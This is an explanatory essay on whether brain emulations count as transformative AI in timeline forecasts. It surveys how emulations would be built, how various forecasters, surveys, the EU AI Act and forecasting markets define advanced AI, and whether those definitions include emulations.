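# Whether Brain Emulations Count as Transformative AI in Timeline Forecasts

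## Brain emulation, transformative AI and timeline forecasts

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a scanned brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has made one of a human brain, and researchers still struggle to emulate even the brains of worms and flies. Transformative AI is AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky set out that idea in 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Emulated human workers would run on computers and might change the economy as much as any other software could, so anyone who forecasts when transformative AI will arrive has to decide whether emulations count.

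Whether a timeline forecast comes true can depend on whether brain emulations count as transformative AI. Suppose a forecaster writes in 2026 that transformative AI will probably exist by 2060. In the 2050s a company learns to copy human brains into software, and by 2058 cheap copies do most of the work that people used to do. AI that engineers train from data has meanwhile stalled well short of that. The forecast seems correct in that machines have changed the economy about as much as the forecaster expected, and on time. But a critic could fairly reply that the forecaster got the date right and the technology wrong, because no engineer designed the minds doing the work.

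Sources differ on whether brain emulation is a kind of AI. *Whole brain emulation*, a web page from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls emulation a way of creating a kind of artificial intelligence and counts it as a form of transformative AI. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary aimed partly at research funders, distinguishes the two by comparing the brain to a diamond, AI to cut glass and an emulation to a diamond grown in a laboratory.

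### How an emulation would be made

The standard description of brain emulation comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It divides the job into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) covers the same ground but puts more weight on an earlier stage, the recording of living brains, because researchers cannot yet work out from a dead brain's structure how its cells behaved.

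Scanning a brain in the necessary detail destroys it. Technicians fix the tissue chemically to preserve its structure, then cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick. They image each section with an electron microscope, which can show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Expansion microscopy, a newer alternative, swells the tissue until a light microscope can show synapses too, and it preserves molecular labels that electron microscopy mostly misses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

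Software then lines up the slices and follows every branch of every neuron from one slice to the next, while people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers have complete connectomes for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The largest human sample mapped at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, and people had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

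Besides a wiring diagram, a brain emulation needs the strength of each synapse and the conditions under which each neuron fires, and obtaining these may be the hardest part. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, report that the size of a synapse and the types of cell it joins predict a good part of its effect in some classes of neuron, but that synapses that look alike can behave differently. Recorded activity is not enough to determine the parameters either, since many different settings produce the same activity. They propose training a machine-learning system on tissue that experimenters have tested alive and then imaged in molecular detail, so that it can estimate the parameters of other tissue from images alone. Nobody has yet assembled the paired data that such training needs. They suggest testing the method first on the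 retina, because light goes in, nerve signals come out and scientists know its cell types well. They accept that if the method fails even there, the programme fails.

The missing rules also have to cover how the brain changes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong memo written with the help of an AI model, sorts the rules by timescale. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and the biophysics of that response is well established. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes to hours, and the brain grows and prunes them over days to weeks. Scientists understand the molecular machinery behind these slower changes much less well. A model with only the fast rules is "frozen". It might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form a memory. A frozen copy of an accountant could not replace the accountant at work, so the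 slow rules matter a good deal for forecasts of economic effects.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that brain emulation does not require a theory of how the brain thinks. Builders need only the parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, and intelligence should then emerge from the model as it does from the brain. The argument assumes what they call scale separation. This means that at some level of detail coarser than single atoms, a model can replace everything finer with a summary and still behave correctly, much as a programmer can think in bits and ignore the currents inside a chip. They acknowledge that if brains have no such level, emulation is infeasible.

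Finally, the model needs a body, real or virtual, to supply sensory input and carry out its commands. The most publicised attempt so far is a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 fly neurons connected to a simulated insect body. When the virtual fly touches sugar, the program activates the matching taste neurons and computes how activity spreads through the wiring. It then reads the activity of a handful of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain and uses it to set the body's speed, turning, grooming or feeding. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop repeats every 15 milliseconds. Eon Systems acknowledges that learning, plasticity and hormonal changes are largely absent.

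The demonstration drew a sharp reply after the company's chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fly. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that the body already had controllers for walking and grooming, so the brain model mostly switched ready-made routines on and off. Even random signals could have produced behaviour that looked like a fly's. That seems right, and it limits what anyone can conclude from an emulation's behaviour. A test of the copy has to compare its internal activity with that of the living animal.

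### Emulations, uploads and de novo AI

The same concern with internal activity lies behind the usual distinction between an emulation and a simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom give it a mathematical form. Let a system have a state x(t) at time t, a rule f that takes it to its next state under inputs I, and a function g that turns its state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this definition is too demanding for a brain copy. Brains are very plausibly chaotic, so tiny initial differences would grow until the original and the copy diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard,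 in which the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have done.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain.

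Although the diary model is humanlike, it is de novo AI, meaning AI that people design or train as software rather than copy from a scanned brain. Today's chatbots are also de novo, even though they learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Whether a system is de novo depends on where its workings came from, so a de novo system could be more or less humanlike than any given emulation.

An upload is an emulation that preserves a particular person's memories and personality. The roadmap's scale of success criteria illustrates why the distinction is useful, though people often use "upload" and "emulation" interchangeably in casual speech. A "species generic" emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and could learn as people do, without being recognisable as any particular person. An "individual" emulation would keep most of the memories and skills of the original brain. The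 Carboncopies Foundation makes the same distinction for fly models. It considers a model generic if it lacks an individual's memories or synaptic strengths, and says that calling such a model an upload misleads the public.

Whether an upload would be the same person as the original is another famously difficult question. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines that a scanner copies Dave without harming him, leaving a biological Dave and a digital one. Most people would say the biological one is still Dave. But if the digital one is only a copy, it is hard to see how destroying the original would turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers leans towards thinking a person could survive destructive uploading, but admits he would hesitate to try it.

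A forecaster can leave that question open. Sandberg and Bostrom place an emulation that can fill a social role, for instance by performing every task of a normally human job, higher on the same scale, and they list consciousness and personal identity as separate criteria. They note that reaching the job-filling level does not appear to require any strong metaphysical assumption. An economy does not need uploads specifically, either. A generic emulation that could learn a trade might be enough, though an upload of an experienced surgeon would already be trained.

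### Reading a timeline forecast

A timeline forecast gives, for each future year, the probability that a specified kind of AI will exist by then. The probabilities are cumulative, so each includes the chance that the AI appeared in an earlier year, and they never fall from one year to the next. Some forecasters publish a probability for only one year. In May 2016, Karnofsky wrote that he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. This gives a probability of at least 10% by 2036, but no separate estimate for other years.

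People most often quote the median date, the year by which the forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. It is the year at which the curve reaches 50% on the vertical axis.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) forecasts emulation itself and is useful here as an example, though its dates should not be taken as current. It starts from Sandberg's guesses about when computers would be powerful enough, when scanning would work and when neuroscientists could turn a scan into a running model. Each of 100,000 simulation runs drew three dates from those guesses and took the latest as the arrival date, since an emulation needs all three advances. The cumulative probability for a given year is the share of runs in which emulation arrived before it: 2.4% for 2040, 25% for 2053, 50% for 2064 and 75% for 2080. The median date is 2064, but this is not a prediction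 that emulation will arrive that year, since a quarter of the probability lies before 2053 and another quarter after 2080.

Those percentages also assume that emulation eventually arrives, a condition that a headline would probably omit. In a fifth of the runs, computers never became powerful enough, and counting those runs as failures multiplies every figure by 0.8. The chance by 2064 falls to 40% and the chance by 2080 to 60%, which moves the median to somewhere between those years. Sandberg warns against reading much into the one-fifth figure, but any forecast that includes a chance of emulation never arriving will have a later median than the same forecast with that chance excluded.

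The model forecasts when the first emulation will arrive, whatever its cost. Sandberg estimates that emulations begin to compete with human workers at roughly a million dollars each, and the first one cost at least that much in the 56% of runs where computing power was the last requirement to be met. A forecast of when emulations transform the economy would therefore often be later, even under the same assumptions about scanners, computers and neurons.

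A timeline curve is meaningless until someone defines the event being forecast. Karnofsky recognised this in 2016 and added a more detailed definition to his one-sentence version, partly to help readers judge whether transformative AI had arrived. Forecasting tournaments go further and publish resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. If the rules don't cover emulations, whoever resolves the question has to decide afterwards whether they count, perhaps with money or reputations at stake.

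Suppose two forecasters agree on all the facts, and both are certain that emulations will do most human work from 2058 and that de novo AI will do so only from 2075. The first forecasts the arrival of the first transformative system of either kind and reports 2058, while the second forecasts de novo AI alone and reports 2075. The seventeen-year gap comes entirely from their definitions. If they shared the same uncertainty about these dates, each would report a cumulative probability for each year instead of a single date. The inclusive forecast's probability would never be lower than the exclusive one's, because any system that meets the narrower definition also meets the wider one.

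In practice, the gap between the curves depends on how soon each technology could arrive. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human brain emulation is likely a few decades away. If de novo AI transforms the world well before then, the choice of definition will hardly change the forecast date. The choice matters a great deal in the imagined case, where the second forecaster would tell a government preparing for machines that do most human work to expect them in 2075, but they would arrive in 2058.

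## What the definitions say about emulations

Few definitions of advanced AI mention emulations, so whether they count usually depends on words chosen for other reasons. Most definitions combine a test of what a system can do, or how much it changes the world, with a noun for the kind of thing that must pass the test, such as "AI", "machine" or "computer program". Emulated workers would pass most of the tests, at least once they became cheap, so whether they count usually depends on whether the noun covers them, and forecasters rarely define the noun.

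### Transformative AI

Karnofsky's rough definition requires "AI that precipitates a transition". If cheap copies of human brains did most of the world's work, few people would dispute that a transition had happened. But it would be unclear whether AI had precipitated it, because Karnofsky never defines "AI".

He leaves some hints about whether emulations count. He describes his definitions as agnostic about many comparisons between AI systems and human minds, and notes that a system could count without humanlike consciousness or emotions. Presumably a system that had them could count too, so an emulation would not be disqualified for being too much like a person. He also writes that many paths lead to transformative AI and that some of them do not involve replicating most of what human brains do, which suggests that others might. But he ends with a list of other technologies that could transform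 the world, which includes biology that lets people understand and modify the brain far better than they can now. The list does not name emulation. He may have counted it as AI, included it in biology, or not thought about it.

His more detailed definition has three clauses, and a system has to satisfy only one. The clause about science covers AI systems that could do, "unaided by humans", everything human scientists have to do to develop a technology that goes on to drive the transition. Emulations of working scientists could do this almost by definition. The clause has no cost limit, so even a small, very expensive team of them might qualify.

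"Unaided by humans" is hard to apply to emulations, though, because someone who thinks an upload is the same person as the original might say that humans did all the research. Karnofsky explains that he stressed unaided research to distinguish such systems clearly from the AI of 2016, so he probably meant without help from people outside the machine. On that reading, the emulated scientists meet the condition.

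The clause about jobs covers AI systems that can perform, unaided, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or for more than half of all wages, at costs "in the same range as what it would cost to employ humans". Emulations could do the thinking in any of these jobs, but they would need robot bodies for farming or building work.

The cost condition is harder to meet. Emulations might at first be too expensive for ordinary work, as in many runs of Sandberg's model. An emulation that thinks at a tenth of human speed needs ten hours of computing to do an hour's work, so to meet the condition, each hour of computing can cost at most about a tenth of a worker's hourly wage. The clause therefore excludes expensive emulations however "AI" is defined, but it excludes cheap ones only if the definition of AI leaves out emulations.

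The remaining clause covers surveillance, autonomous weapons or other "AI-centric technology" that becomes the main driver of a transition. An emulation industry would satisfy this clause if and only if emulations are AI, so the clause can't be used to decide whether they are.

Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, partly because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to a much smaller change than the definition requires. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the original industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war.

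Emulation could matter a great deal without being transformative by Muehlhauser's definition. If it gave a few thousand rich people a digital afterlife and psychiatrists a better way to test drugs, it would be among the most famous inventions in history but would barely change the trends in his charts. He adds that the full impact need not occur within the forecast period, as long as AI has more or less locked it in by then. A forecaster could therefore date transformative emulation to the year when cheap copies began to spread, before the economy had finished changing.

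Karnofsky later changed the wording but still left open whether emulations count. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he describes transformative AI as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He focuses on AI systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It is unclear whether "automate" covers emulations, since a laboratory that gives its research to emulated scientists has arguably hired new staff rather than automated the work.

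### High-level machine intelligence

Surveys of experts have mostly used a different term. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report on a survey from 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as one that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They deliberately chose a behavioural definition, and they coined a new name because familiar terms, including "artificial intelligence", would have associated the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions.

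Their questionnaire also makes it fairly clear that emulations count. Before asking for dates, they asked which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. Whole brain emulation was one of the 17 options, and 29% of the 170 respondents chose it. Some may have meant only that brain scans would inspire other designs, but a separate option, "algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience", would have suited that view better.

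Among respondents who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% chose emulation, while none of the 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI researchers did. The definition covers emulations, but those researchers presumably had other kinds of machine in mind when they gave their dates.

An earlier poll includes emulations even more clearly. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) defined human-level machine intelligence as one that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks" and asked participants at a conference how similar the first such machine would be to the human brain. One of the three possible answers was "extremely close to biology", with whole brain emulation and uploading given as examples, and 8 of the 32 respondents picked it. The poll was informal and the respondents were self-selected, so the share means little,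 but the inclusion of that answer shows that an emulation could be the first human-level machine intelligence under the poll's definition.

One emulation might not meet Müller and Bostrom's test. An emulated accountant can do accounts, but she can't work in most other professions, for the same reasons the original can't. If "a typical human" means a person picked at random, an emulation of an ordinary person passes immediately, because it does everything about as well as an ordinary person does. If it means a typical member of each profession, no single emulation passes without a lot of training, although a large collection of emulated specialists would. Müller and Bostrom mention that one expert complained that he could not say what a typical human was, and they concede that they could have specified what they meant by "most".

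Muehlhauser tried to tighten the definition in a 2016 study of AI timelines. His version requires a machine to be able to match the median paid worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. A very expensive emulation could still meet the cost limit. For a job that costs an employer $50,000 a year, the machine could cost up to $500 million a year.

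The six-month training limit is much stricter, because surgeons take years to train. An emulation running at twenty times human speed could fit ten years of experience into six months, but one running at human speed could not. Muehlhauser suggests changing the numbers to suit the purpose of the forecast, and a forecaster who cares about emulations would need to consider the training limit in particular.

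The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first of these surveys, defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines" can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) repeats the definition for the 2023 survey, with instructions to respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

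A computer running an emulation is a machine in the ordinary sense, and the plural "machines" allows different emulations to do different jobs, so an emulated accountant need only do accounting. The comparison with human workers is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's because the machines must outperform people. A faithful copy of a good worker would only match the original, so the emulations would have to run faster, be copied from the best people in each field or gain from copying in some other way. They would also have to be cheaper than people. Emulations that met these conditions would count under the feasibility instruction even if governments banned them from working.

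However, the glossary of AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) restates high-level machine intelligence as "AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The respondents had all published at major AI conferences and could see from the title that the survey was about progress in AI, so most of them probably never considered emulations.

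The choice of "machines" over "AI" seems to be weak evidence about what respondents were forecasting, because similar questions produced very different forecasts. AI Impacts asked other respondents about full automation of labour, which happens when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, 69 years later.

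Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence without the word "AI", but Muehlhauser and Karnofsky both introduce it as an "AI system" that can do most professions. This weakens what would otherwise be the best textual argument for counting emulations as transformative AI. Karnofsky writes that anything fitting the description of high-level machine intelligence would likely satisfy his clause about jobs. Müller and Bostrom's description fits emulations, so cheap emulations would seem to be transformative AI. But Karnofsky was referring to his own paraphrase, which describes an "AI system", and whether emulations count as AI is the point in dispute.

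### Computer programs

Some forecasters define transformative AI as software, which by definition includes emulations. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a long forecast of transformative AI for Open Philanthropy in 2020, defines it in an interview on the podcast AXRP as "a software program or set of software programs" with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution. Her report also uses the word "software". An emulation with that much impact would therefore count.

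Cotra measures the impact by economic growth. Transformative AI makes growth about ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25, or grows roughly 32% a year. She explains in the same interview that the definition deliberately specifies only the effect, partly to avoid arguments over whether a system has feelings or can love. In another interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she repeats that the term is meant to be "relatively agnostic about the form", although there she speaks of "AI systems".

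Cotra's forecast is narrower than her definition. As a stand-in for transformative AI, she estimates when somebody could afford to train a single machine-learning model that would transform the economy if people ran copies of it everywhere. Her benchmark for such a model is a "virtual human" who could do remote work about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person. This nearly describes an emulated office worker, and Cotra considers it sufficient for a transformation, but her virtual human is produced by training rather than by scanning a brain.

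When she explained why transformative AI might arrive sooner than the model implies, she mentioned hand-written code and collections of specialised models, but not emulation. So although her definition includes emulations, her model's dates are only for de novo AI.

Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, which forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), has the same mismatch. It defines AGI as "computer program(s)" that can do "virtually any cognitive task as well as any human". The programs must also cost no more than a human would for the same task, which is slightly stricter than Karnofsky's "same range".

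No emulation of one person could match the best human at everything, but Davidson's definition of AGI includes an optional plural, so a library of emulated experts would qualify if it were cheap enough. However, Davidson's probabilities come largely from how long the field of AI has existed and how fast it is growing. The field that slices and images brains could succeed or fail on a very different schedule.

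### Definitions in use in 2026

Recent forecasting surveys mostly use the term "AI". The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines human-level machine intelligence as "AIs being better than humans at every cognitive task". It keeps the older name, but its definition refers to "AIs" instead of "machines", which removes the main reason for thinking that emulations count. The definition doesn't clearly exclude them either, because it doesn't explain what "AIs" means. The forecasters' median was 2030, so the organisers had little reason to worry about brain scanning.

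The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a "commercially available AI system" that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. The median expert put its arrival at 2050, assuming it comes before 2100.

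Emulations could meet the performance test if people copied outstanding professionals and ran the copies fast. The cost limit is looser than Davidson's but still excludes emulations that only a government could afford. The "commercially available" requirement might be an obstacle, because if courts decided that emulated people had the right to refuse work, no company could sell access to them as it sells access to a chatbot, even if they ran much of the economy.

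The Institute's panellists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The panellists at that time would therefore decide by vote whether an emulation is an AI system. A forecaster who expects emulations to arrive first has to predict that vote as well as the technology.

### The legal definition in the European Union

Lawmakers define AI to settle what a law covers. Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) go through the definition phrase by phrase, and an emulation easily satisfies most of it.

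"Machine-based" covers a very wide range of computing systems, and the Commission includes even biological systems that provide computational capacity. An emulated worker would meet the autonomy requirement because it would act without constant human control. A system may adapt after deployment but does not have to, so the law could apply even to an emulation that never learns. A system's objectives can be implicit and deduced from its behaviour, as an observer might deduce an emulated person's ambitions.

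The difficulty is the word "infers", which the European Commission interprets as referring mainly to how developers build the system. The Commission names two families of technique: machine learning, in which a system learns from data how to achieve an objective, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which a system reasons from knowledge that people have encoded. An emulation infers in the everyday sense, because it takes in information and works out what to do, but copying a brain does not obviously belong to either family.

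There are still decent arguments for including an emulation. The EU AI Act's *Recital 12*, an explanatory passage that accompanies the definition, describes inference partly as a capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". A brain scan is data, and software derives a model from it. If builders used machine learning to estimate the strengths of synapses, as Kording and colleagues propose, they would also be using one of the named techniques. The Commission's examples of knowledge-based AI include early medical systems that encoded what doctors knew. An upload of a doctor would encode that knowledge more literally, although the doctor would never have written it down as rules.

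*Recital 12* also excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". This probably doesn't exclude emulations. Although neuroscientists write the equations for how a model neuron behaves, the wiring and synaptic strengths would come from the brain, and no person defined those. The exclusion also seems aimed at much simpler software.

An emulation probably falls within the Act, but nobody can be sure. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

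### How writers use the words

If a definition leaves open whether "AI" includes emulations, ordinary usage might settle the question, but writers on the subject have not agreed on a usage. In 2011, while drafting an analysis of how machines might come to surpass people, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wanted one term for both human-level AI and whole brain emulations, without stretching the common meaning of "AI". They coined "digital intelligence" for anything artificial with at least a human's general capacity to achieve its goals in many different environments. They evidently thought most readers would not take "AI" to include emulations.

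By 2016 Muehlhauser was referring to "the whole brain emulation approach" to high-level machine intelligence. He also described such intelligence as an AI system, so by his usage an emulation is a kind of AI.

The economist Robin Hanson explicitly counts brain emulations as AI. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he predicts that the next revolution on the scale of farming or industry will come from "human level artificial intelligence in the form of brain emulations", which he calls ems. He uses "usual" AI for the other kind, which people build from hand-coded algorithms, including statistical ones. 80,000 Hours also calls emulation a kind of artificial intelligence, and it asks which would be safer, emulations or "other forms" of human-level AI.

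People who compare the two technologies tend to call both "AI" and add a qualifier when they mean only one. People who write about AI in general rarely add the qualifier, so it is hard to tell whether they are excluding emulations or have forgotten them. Common usage therefore allows "AI" to include emulations, but we can't tell from it whether a given forecaster meant to include them.

### Forecasting questions

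The problem becomes more pressing when someone has to resolve a forecasting question. Resolution criteria can describe an outcome in the world or a system that someone has built, and whether emulations count depends largely on which they describe.

Suppose a question resolves positively if the world economy doubles within two and a half years, the pace that Cotra associates with transformative AI. The criterion doesn't name a technology, so the question resolves positively whether emulations, de novo AI or something else caused the boom. A reader who treats the result as a forecast of AI as engineers now build it will be misled if the forecasters gave emulation a real chance of coming first, and their answers don't show whether they did.

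Whether an outcome criterion is met can also depend on whether emulations count as people. For example, a question might ask whether labour force participation, the share of adults who have or want a job, will fall below 20%. If cheap emulations replaced human workers and statisticians treated them as equipment, participation would collapse and the question would resolve positively. If governments instead counted emulations as people and workers, participation could rise towards 100% in the same economy. Output per person has a similar flaw, because a billion new digital citizens would enlarge the population as well as the economy. Total output is safer because it can be measured without deciding who counts as a person.

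Some questions combine an outcome with a cause. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. Electricity is at level 8, a technology of the century, and agriculture at level 9, a technology of the millennium. Experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10, on a par with the rise of humans. An economy that ran on emulations might well reach level 9, but whoever resolved the question would still have to decide whether to credit AI with it. Karnofsky's phrase "AI that precipitates a transition" leaves the same question open.

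Criteria about a system can avoid these problems with a few extra words. For example, the play-money prediction market Manifold has the question *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* It resolves positively if someone scans and emulates a human brain before 2053 and nobody has yet created human-level AI, which the criteria specify means "non-brain-emulation AI". Without those words, a successful emulation could itself have counted as AGI, making a positive resolution impossible.

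The market's wording still left one case unclear. Daniel Eth, who has published research on brain emulation, asked in the comments what would happen if emulation came first and other forms of AGI followed before 2053. Harlan Stewart, who wrote the market, replied that he would resolve it positively as soon as the emulation appeared, and offered to reimburse anyone the wording had misled. Eth's question also shows that people use the terms inconsistently. His phrase "other forms of AGI" counts emulation as a form of AGI, while the market's title treats AGI and uploading as alternatives.

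The table gives a verdict for each definition. "Undecided" means that the answer depends on whether emulations are AI, which the wording leaves open.

| Definition | Deciding words | Do emulations count? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI, rough version (Karnofsky) | "AI that precipitates a transition" | Undecided |
| Transformative AI, science clause (Karnofsky) | "AI systems"; "unaided by humans" | Undecided, at any cost |
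| Transformative AI, jobs clause (Karnofsky) | "AI systems"; costs in the human range | Out if expensive, otherwise undecided |
| Transformative AI, technology clause (Karnofsky) | "AI-centric technology" | Undecided |
| Transformative AI, later version (Cold Takes) | "AI powerful enough" | Undecided |
| Transformative AI (Cotra, on AXRP) | "software program or set of software programs" | In, if growth speeds up tenfold |
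| Human-level machine intelligence (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) | Emulation offered as a possible answer | In |
| High-level machine intelligence (Müller and Bostrom) | "machine intelligence"; emulation listed as an approach | In, at any cost |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | "unaided machines"; "better and more cheaply" | In, if better and cheaper than people |
| Human-level machine intelligence (AI Futures Project) | "AIs" | Undecided |
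| AGI (Davidson) | "computer program(s)"; no more than human cost | In, if cheap |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | "commercially available AI system" | Undecided until the panel votes |
| AI system (EU AI Act) | "infers" | Undecided, probably in |
| Growth in total output | No technology named | In, unnoticed |
| Labour force participation | No technology named | In, if statisticians do not count emulations as workers |
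| Human-level AI (Manifold market) | "non-brain-emulation AI" | Out |

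## What the term is meant to track

When the wording of a definition doesn't settle a case, its purpose sometimes does. A town that bans vehicles from a park to protect children from traffic probably doesn't mean to ban toy cars. But people use the term "transformative AI" for different purposes. Some want a name for any AI that changes the world enough, some want a summary of progress in one technical field, and others want a deadline for making AI safe. Each purpose supports a different argument about emulations.

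### Size of effect

The argument for counting emulations starts from what they would do to the world:

1. "Transformative AI" picks out developments by how much they change the world.
2. Cheap emulations that people can copy would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
3. The way a mind came about makes no difference to how much it changes the world.
4. Therefore, cheap emulations count as transformative AI.

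The term's history supports the claim that it tracks impact. In 2016 Karnofsky was choosing causes for a grant-making organisation, and he wanted to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply. He suggested asking whether anything in a given cause could compare with the most significant developments in history, and he thought the answer would usually be no. He called AI that might meet this standard "transformative AI". He preferred this term to narrower ones such as "superintelligence" partly because AI might transform the world by excelling in only a few areas, such as generating and testing scientific hypotheses.

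Muehlhauser put the principle more bluntly in his study of timelines, writing that someone weighing risks and benefits is mostly interested in "what machines can do, not how they do it". He also argued that capabilities are probably easier to forecast, because economic incentives push people towards a capability more strongly than towards any particular way of achieving it. For example, it is easier to predict what a given amount of computing will cost in twenty years than which chip design will supply it.

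Karnofsky insists that many paths lead to transformative AI, which fits this attitude. Adding a path can only raise the probability that at least one succeeds, so it seems arbitrary to exclude one because of how it works.

However, the same 2016 post contains good evidence that a large effect is not enough. Karnofsky lists seven other kinds of development that might transform the world: mastery of human biology (including the brain's), very cheap clean energy, radically better manufacturing, social science that could change how people live, global catastrophes such as pandemics, and dramatic shifts in geopolitics or in cultural values. If impact alone made something transformative AI, a sufficiently bad pandemic would qualify. A development has to be AI as well as transformative to count, and nothing in the argument shows that emulations are AI.

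The entry for biology may cover brain emulation. Running a copy of a brain on a computer isn't quite the same as understanding or modifying a living one, but much of the science would be the same. If the entry does cover emulation, then Karnofsky was comparing emulation with transformative AI rather than counting it as a kind of transformative AI.

A defender of the argument could reply that emulations share a more specific kind of effect with AI, perhaps the one Karnofsky describes in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. He thinks science could accelerate explosively if some technology greatly increased the number of "minds" working on it, and he counts humans, digital people and advanced AIs as minds. "Digital people" is his name for simulated people, and his central case is people much like us, perhaps created by uploading. Cheap energy and better factories don't have this effect because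 they help existing minds without adding any.

The category is still too wide because it would include the Duplicator, an imaginary machine that copies people, and nobody would call duplicated biologists AI. Restricting the category to minds that run on computers excludes the Duplicator and still includes emulations. But anyone who thinks AI has to be designed or trained will reject that restriction, so the revised argument is unlikely to persuade its most important audience.

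The claim that cheap emulations would be transformative is better supported. The number of human minds limits how fast people have new ideas, and the population grows slowly. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky describes how copying would remove that limit. More workers would have more ideas, better ideas would pay for more computers, and more computers would run more workers. The world economy has doubled every few decades over the past century, and he thinks copying people could cut the doubling time to a year or even a month.

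Digital people could also run faster than humans, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster. A digital engineer stuck on a problem could make hundreds of copies of herself, have each try a different approach, and then copy whichever one succeeded. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) likewise call emulation "extremely transformative", but say only that it has some chance of appearing within a century.

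One objection is that emulations have no bodies, and many jobs need hands or a human presence. Karnofsky answers that digital people wouldn't need to do every job, only everything involved in making more computers, because each new computer could run more of them. This presumably depends on capable robots, since making computers includes mining metal and building chip factories.

Another objection is that emulations might not be conscious. Karnofsky's companion to the essay, the Cold Takes *Digital People FAQ*, replies that this would hardly change their economic effect. Unconscious copies would be just as productive, and they would believe they were conscious because the people they were copied from believe it of themselves.

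Cost is a bigger worry, because an emulation that costs far more than a human worker won't set off the cycle of growth, however clever it is. The argument applies only to cheap emulations, so it gives no reason to count the first ones as transformative AI if they are expensive.

The remaining claim, that a mind's origin makes no difference to its impact, is plausible for work like an accountant's spreadsheet, which is the same whoever or whatever fills it in. But a mind's origin might affect what people allow others to do with it, which could affect the size of the economic change.

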